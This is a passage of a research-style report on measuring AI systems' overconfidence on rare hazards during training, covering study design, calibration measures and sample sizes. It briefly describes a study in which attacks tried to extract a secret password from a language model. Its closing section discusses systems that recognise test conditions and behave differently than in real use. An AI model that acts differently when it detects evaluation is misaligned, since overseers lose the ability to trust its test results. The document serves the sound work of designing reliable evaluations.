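Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly large losses become rarer. As ξ approaches 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), the straight line on a log scale. The value of ξ greatly affects estimates far from the data. An excess of at least 10σ has a chance of about 1 in 22,000 if ξ is 0, but 1 in 100 if ξ is 0.3. A higher threshold makes the formula more accurate but leaves fewer observations to fit it, and ten observations are far too few to distinguish these two values of ξ reliably. In a simulated financial task, agents trained with this model lost less in extreme scenarios than agents trained on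 the observed losses alone, and behaved similarly in normal conditions.

Schwarzer and Niekum changed the language model instead of the forecasting method. They gave the model a password and instructed it never to reveal it. Rare, especially effective attacks were usually absent from the small test sets but present in deployment. The researchers trained the model to reduce errors in the forecast of its highest risk, with a penalty that kept its behaviour on ordinary prompts close to the original. On new passwords, the training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. Getting both improvements relied on a rule that blocked training signals which would raise a risk score. Without that rule, the forecasts still improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

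## Testing a system at the intermediate stage

To test the three claims, an evaluator needs to measure both accuracy and confidence on the same rare hazards at several stages of training, because a low failure rate does not show how confident a system is when it fails. None of the studies described so far recorded all of these together, but existing evaluations include most of the steps.

### Choosing hazards and counting them

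Before seeing any results, the evaluator should write a rule that assigns test items to hazard groups. The rule should depend on the input, such as the temperature of the road, and never on the system's errors. If a group contains only items the system got wrong, accuracy on that group is zero and the rare-case gap equals the system's average confidence on those items.

In *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) tested whether removing duplicated text from medical training data would help a model recognise diseases, and expected it to help more with rare ones. Recognition improved overall, but not reliably more for rare diseases. A researcher who redefined "rare" after seeing such a result could easily find an extra benefit that was due to chance.

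The next step is to estimate how often each hazard appears in the training data. Searching for a name can give badly wrong counts. "Buffalo" may mean a city or an American football team, and an article about the team may call it only "the Bills". Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, labelled the people, places and things that each passage of Wikipedia mentions, directly or indirectly. Over 97% of the passages found with these labels mentioned the person, place or thing being searched for, compared with as low as 27% for ordinary text search. They also trained 12 small language models on this text, saved 110 checkpoints per pass through the data, and recorded which training step contained each passage. An evaluator can therefore count how often a fact had appeared in a model's training data by any checkpoint.

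Larger collections may require sampling. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated name frequencies for the language model OLMo 2 from a random 10% of its training documents. A name that appears in 10 documents has a 35% chance of being absent from such a sample. The study left out names with a count of zero, partly because the software may have failed to recognise them. An evaluator of rare hazards should keep zero-count cases as a separate group, because they may include the rarest hazards.

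### Common items that are equally hard

Overconfidence on rare items could simply reflect their difficulty (the hard-easy effect), so the evaluator also needs common items that are equally difficult. One approach is to vary a task's familiarity while keeping its structure the same. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) compared common and rare versions of seven tasks, such as translating into better-known and lesser-known forms of Pig Latin. Language models did substantially better on the common version of all seven.

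A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. On a task with acronyms, o1 scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, but used far more tokens on the rare one. A system can therefore be about as accurate on rare cases as on common ones but need more reasoning to get there, so the length of the reasoning is worth recording too.

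*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) kept the grammar of a sentence fixed and changed only how common its words were. A model had to give "Victoria finds this book" a higher probability than the same sentence with "these". The rare-word version contrasted "this reformist" with "these reformist". The test covered 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each kind at each of three levels of word frequency. Seven base models were only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points less accurate with the rarest words than with common ones.

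The probability of the sentences themselves fell steadily as the words became rarer. But this is not a fall in confidence about the grammar, because rare words make the right and wrong sentences less probable together. If L₁ and L₂ are the log-probabilities of the two sentences, the model's confidence in its choice is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−|L₁ − L₂|))

White and Arase report that the average difference between the right and wrong sentences hardly changed. An evaluator could apply this formula to every pair to calculate the rare-case gap for a test already matched for grammar.

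Where no such pairs exist, the evaluator can use blurred photographs of common things. Since accuracy on rare items changes during training, each checkpoint needs its own level of blur. The evaluator should set this level with one batch of photographs and measure confidence on another. Picking individual photographs that the system got wrong would fill the control group with mistakes and exaggerate the gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

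An evaluator can also estimate difficulty from other models' results. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) measured each item's difficulty by how many of three other models solved it. Among items of equal difficulty, stated confidence still separated right from wrong attempts, with an average AUROC of 0.74. But *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) points out that one model may be confident on a problem that most others find hard. The evaluator should therefore check that the two groups have equal accuracy for the system under test.

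Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, controlled for task difficulty by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. However, this method excludes any task the agent always fails, including those with a hazard that causes failure every time, perhaps the most dangerous kind.

### Following one system through training

The evaluator then gives every checkpoint the same items. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) did this with public language model checkpoints in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*. They used seven checkpoints of Olmo 3, from between 10% and 100% of its pretraining, and six of Marin 8B.

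A confidence score might reflect the question more than the model's knowledge. Models tend to learn common facts early and keep them, and may never learn obscure ones, so a score that was always high for famous topics would look good at every checkpoint. To rule this out, one study used questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another answered incorrectly. Because the question is the same at both checkpoints, a useful score has to change with the model's knowledge.

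One such score added up the probabilities of different wordings of the model's answer. For Marin 8B, its AUROC was 0.886 over all the quiz questions from *Jeopardy* but 0.760 on the selected ones. A confidence score that works well overall may therefore be slower to reflect what a model has just learned or forgotten.

Selecting questions by their results also distorts calibration. Exactly one of the two checkpoints is right on each selected question, so their average accuracy is 50% however good they are. Victor Wang and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the two confidence values p₁ and p₂, so that the first becomes

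p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

and the second becomes 1 minus this number. Confidence values of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.86 and 0.14. The correction assumes that, given these values, whether one checkpoint is right doesn't depend on whether the other is.

An evaluator without checkpoints can compare finished models of increasing ability, preferably with the same architecture and training data. A peak in overconfidence across these models would be only weak evidence of a peak within one model's training, as with the 56 classifiers of Krumpl and colleagues.

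### Choosing a measure of confidence

Output probability is the better measure for pretraining checkpoints, because these models are poor at stating their confidence. Victor Wang and colleagues had a model produce ten likely answers and added the probabilities of those with the same meaning. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.5 and "the city of Paris" 0.2, the confidence is 0.7.

A finished assistant may need separate treatment. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that ordinary pretraining produces calibrated answers, but that later reinforcement learning or reasoning before the answer can break this calibration. If the gap between confidence and accuracy is larger in the released assistant than in the last pretraining checkpoint, the change in training method could be the reason.

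Training can also change which measure is more informative. Hathidara trained agents to state the probability that they would complete a task. Before training, the certainty of the agent's word choices predicted success better than its stated confidence did in all three environments. Afterwards, stated confidence was the better predictor. In a simulated web shop, its AUROC was 0.850, compared with 0.430 for word choices. A value below 0.5 means that the agent's words tended to be more certain in attempts that failed. An evaluator who recorded only one measure could easily misread the trend, so it is safer to record both and decide beforehand which will test the claims.

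A test also has to compare confidence with accuracy. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the model LLaDA's confidence averaged 0.68 on the rarest tokens and 0.88 on the most common ones. As with rare entities, the lower confidence on rare tokens counts against the overconfidence claim only if accuracy fell no further than confidence did.

To measure abstention, the evaluator should state the reward for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". Otherwise, the instructions don't specify how cautious a model should be. When Haotian Zong and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if they were uncertain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B only 0.2%. If the evaluator also asks for a best guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues did, the evaluator can plot a risk-coverage curve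 for each hazard group.

### An invented example

The table shows invented results for a system tested at three checkpoints. Rare cases make up 1% of the data.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy, common cases | Accuracy, rare cases | Confidence, rare cases | Rare-case gap | Effect on overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70% | 20% | 45% | 25 points | 0.25 points |
| Middle | 95% | 30% | 80% | 50 points | 0.5 points |
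| Late | 99% | 75% | 85% | 10 points | 0.1 points |

The gap doubles between the first two checkpoints because confidence rises by 35 points and accuracy by only 10. Even at its largest, the gap adds only half a point to the average difference between confidence and accuracy over all cases. If the system were underconfident by half a point on common cases, the overall average would be almost zero.

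Suppose the evaluator also blurs common photographs until the middle checkpoint gets 30% of them right, and its confidence on them is 60%, a gap of 30 points. Low accuracy alone could then account for 30 points of the 50-point gap on rare cases, and rarity may explain the other 20.

### How many items the test needs

If p is the accuracy and e is the margin of error, the number of independent items needed for a 95% confidence interval is about

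n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Estimating an accuracy of 30% on rare cases to within 5 points takes about 323 of those cases. An evaluator who drew cases at random would need about 32,000 draws to find that many if the rare cases occurred once in 100, or 3.2 million if they occurred once in 10,000.

Collecting or building hazards directly is therefore usually better. Hand-built hazards take less work, but people tend to choose memorable or difficult ones, which can exaggerate the gap. A good compromise is to fix a range of road temperatures, speeds and types of bend, and draw each test at random from it. Importance sampling can then convert the results into an estimate of the failure rate under natural conditions.

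Detecting a small change between checkpoints takes more items than detecting a large one. The 25-point rise in the example would be obvious with 323 items. But if the gap rose by only 5 points, the evaluator would need roughly 1,160 items at each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming the same accuracy as in the example, independent results and the same confidence on every item. Using the same items at both checkpoints usually reduces the number needed, because an item that is hard at one checkpoint tends to be hard at the next. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such paired comparisons, and the software library *evalci* (2026) calculates the number of items needed.

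Variations of the same hazard add less information than new hazards. If m versions of each hazard have a correlation of ρ between their results, the effective number of items is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten versions of each hazard and a correlation of 0.5 between versions, 323 items provide only about as much information as 59 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this correlation by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. It also cites an estimate that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If so, a reported margin of 5 points should be between 8 and 13.

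### Which curves would support the claims

The evaluator can now plot the rare-case gap against accuracy on common cases. An ordinary percentage scale squeezes the later checkpoints together, so it helps to plot the log-odds of accuracy instead. On this scale, the three checkpoints in the example lie at 0.8, 2.9 and 4.6. A second plot against training steps is useful because the gap may keep changing after accuracy on common cases levels off.

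The overconfidence claim holds at any checkpoint where the gap is clearly above zero. The matched common items then help show whether rarity or difficulty causes the gap. If the gap is zero or negative at every checkpoint, the claim is false for this system and these hazards.

If overconfidence peaks at the intermediate stage, the gap must rise and then fall, and it must be largest when accuracy is high on common cases but still low on rare ones. The example fits this pattern, with the gap rising from 25 to 50 points and then falling to 10. The evaluator has to test early enough to see the rise. Someone who tested only the middle and late checkpoints would see only the fall and could wrongly conclude that overconfidence was worst at the start.

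The spillover claim predicts that confidence on rare cases will rise with accuracy on common ones. The example fits this too, but the same pattern would appear if confidence grew with training time. If confidence on rare cases kept rising while accuracy on common ones stayed flat, something other than growing competence must be the cause. Showing that competence is the cause requires an experiment that changes the training data.

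### Changing only the frequency

An experiment could train several copies of one network on 100,000 examples each. The examples include two similar hazards, A and B, and a coin toss decides which is rare first. Filler examples come from an unrelated task.

| Run | Common cases | Filler | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 89,000 | 50 | 950 |
| 2 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 50 | 950 |
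| 3 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 950 | 50 |

Runs 1 and 2 test the spillover claim. Both runs train the network for the same length of time and include hazard A equally often, but run 2 includes nine times as many common cases. The results support the claim if the network is more accurate on common cases and more confident about A in run 2 than in run 1. The extra confidence is a problem only if accuracy on A does not rise as much.

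Comparing runs 2 and 3 tests the effect of frequency. Both runs use the same test items for hazard A, so the content is equally difficult. The network will probably be less accurate on A in run 2, where A is rare, so the evaluator still needs blurred common items to separate the effect of rarity from that of low accuracy. The evaluator should repeat all three runs with different random starting weights and other pairs of hazards.

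Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026) made nearly the same comparison as the one between runs 1 and 2 in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*. They trained networks to predict how simulated objects move after a collision, which depends on hidden properties such as bounciness. Each network saw a short video demonstrating the current rule, then predicted a new collision under the same rule. Rare rules always made up 5% of training, while the most common rules were 1, 4 or 16 times as frequent.

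Each test used two futures calculated from the same starting position, one under the rare rule in the video and one under a common rule. In one example, a competing method's prediction after the collision was closer to the common rule's future, despite the evidence in the video. The tests measured errors in the predicted motion but not confidence. An evaluator could measure confidence by having a network divide its probability between the two futures.

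The common rules replaced other training cases, which made up 90% of training at a ratio of 1 to 1 but only 15% at 16 to 1. Any increase in confidence could therefore come from less varied training. Unrelated filler avoids this particular problem, although run 1 also has fewer varied examples of the main task.

Their own method makes the influence of frequency adjustable after training. It chooses the rule with the lowest value of

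cost of explaining the video − τ × log(number of training examples)

The system chooses a rare rule over a common one if the rare rule explains the video better by more than τ times the natural logarithm of the ratio between their frequencies. With τ = 1 and a ratio of 16, the advantage has to exceed about 2.8. Setting τ to zero removes the preference for common rules without retraining the network, so it directly tests whether that preference causes an error.

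Existing language models would allow a cheaper test. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted texts such as biographies and test questions into the training data, with the number of copies of each assigned at random from 0 to 256. They trained some models on 100 billion tokens and others on 500 billion, with the same inserted texts. The models trained on 500 billion tokens recalled most kinds of inserted text less well. The data and checkpoints are public, so an evaluator could measure confidence on these facts without training a new model. However, those models also had five times as much training, so this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of competence from that of training time. The invented biographies that Zucchet and colleagues used would allow tighter control.

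In such experiments, an evaluator should measure confidence directly rather than infer it from the number of false answers. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) varied how many facts appeared exactly once in training. False statements and miscalibration generally rose and fell together. But giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, could halve the rate of false statements while making calibration worse.

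### Leaked hazards and convenient groups

If test hazards leak into the training data, the system may memorise them without learning to handle new ones. In the *Hubble* models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test question raised accuracy on three of the test sets. Training on leaked questions did little or nothing to improve accuracy on unseen questions from the same sets. Before training, Wei and colleagues removed 7,540 documents that matched their inserted texts, so that they knew the true number of copies.

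If test hazards leak into the training data late in training, the measured gap between confidence and accuracy can shrink even though the system is just as overconfident about new hazards. Suppose a system has 30% accuracy and 80% confidence at the middle checkpoint and doesn't improve on unleaked hazards after that, but a fifth of the hazards leak before the last checkpoint. If it answers all the leaked ones correctly with 99% confidence, its overall accuracy rises to 44% and its confidence to 84%, so the measured gap falls from 50 to 40 points. The evaluator can check for this by writing some new hazards after training has ended.

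Choosing groups after seeing the results produces gaps that are due to chance. If 20 groups have no real gap and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. *evalci* corrects for all the comparisons a user runs, including those the user might otherwise leave out of a report. One of its methods requires the smallest of 20 p-values to be below 0.0025. For the main online experiment, Hathidara went further and fixed in advance the measure, the evaluation criterion and, for three of the training methods, the rule for choosing a checkpoint.

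### Peaks produced by noise

Random variation often produces a peak in the middle. If the true gap is the same at ten checkpoints and the measurement errors are independent, there is an 80% chance that the highest measurement is neither the first nor the last. With 323 rare items per checkpoint, the highest measurement will be about 4 points above the true gap on average.

To check an apparent peak, the evaluator can use half the items to find the checkpoint with the largest gap and the other half to measure that gap. This prevents luck in the choice of items from exaggerating the peak, but it doesn't rule out fluctuations in the network itself. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that differences between neighbouring checkpoints can change the ranking of models. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that the usefulness of confidence scores could drop considerably from one pass through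 the data to the next. A convincing peak should therefore span several neighbouring checkpoints and appear in more than one training run.

The evaluator should also decide in advance how flat a curve has to be to count as evidence against a peak. A test that finds no significant rise may have been too small to detect one. So if a change of less than 5 points would not matter, for example, the whole confidence interval for the change has to lie between −5 and +5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses limits of this kind, and also compares two samples from the same model to check that the method finds no difference where none exists.

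### When test hazards look artificial

A system may behave differently in a test because the hazards do not look real. A driving simulator might draw ice as a bright white sheet, which a car could easily learn to avoid. The car's confidence would then fall at the right moment in every test but stay high on real black ice. A language model might similarly recognise the format of an exam question and abstain more often than in ordinary conversation.

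One check is to train a separate classifier to tell staged hazards from recordings of real ones. If it succeeds, the system under test could detect the same differences. Even if it fails, the system might detect a difference the classifier missed, so the evaluator should also compare the system's confidence on staged hazards with its confidence on a small set of real ones. With 50 real hazards and an accuracy of 30%, the standard error of the gap is about 6 points, so this comparison would reveal only large differences.

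Presenting hundreds of hazards in a row can also reveal to a system that it is being tested, especially if it remembers earlier cases. Airports avoid this by mixing their fictitious weapons into normal work. Hiding 323 hazards at their natural frequency of 1% would again take about 32,000 cases. Raising the frequency to 10% would reduce this to 3,230, but might make the system more alert than in normal use.

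Common and rare items should also share the same test software and instructions. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) used two versions of its software, each covering a different range of rarity, so its results cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of the software. Stated confidence was also about 27 points lower when the test disclosed outcomes immediately instead of together at the end. A difference that large could easily hide a rare-case gap or be mistaken for one.
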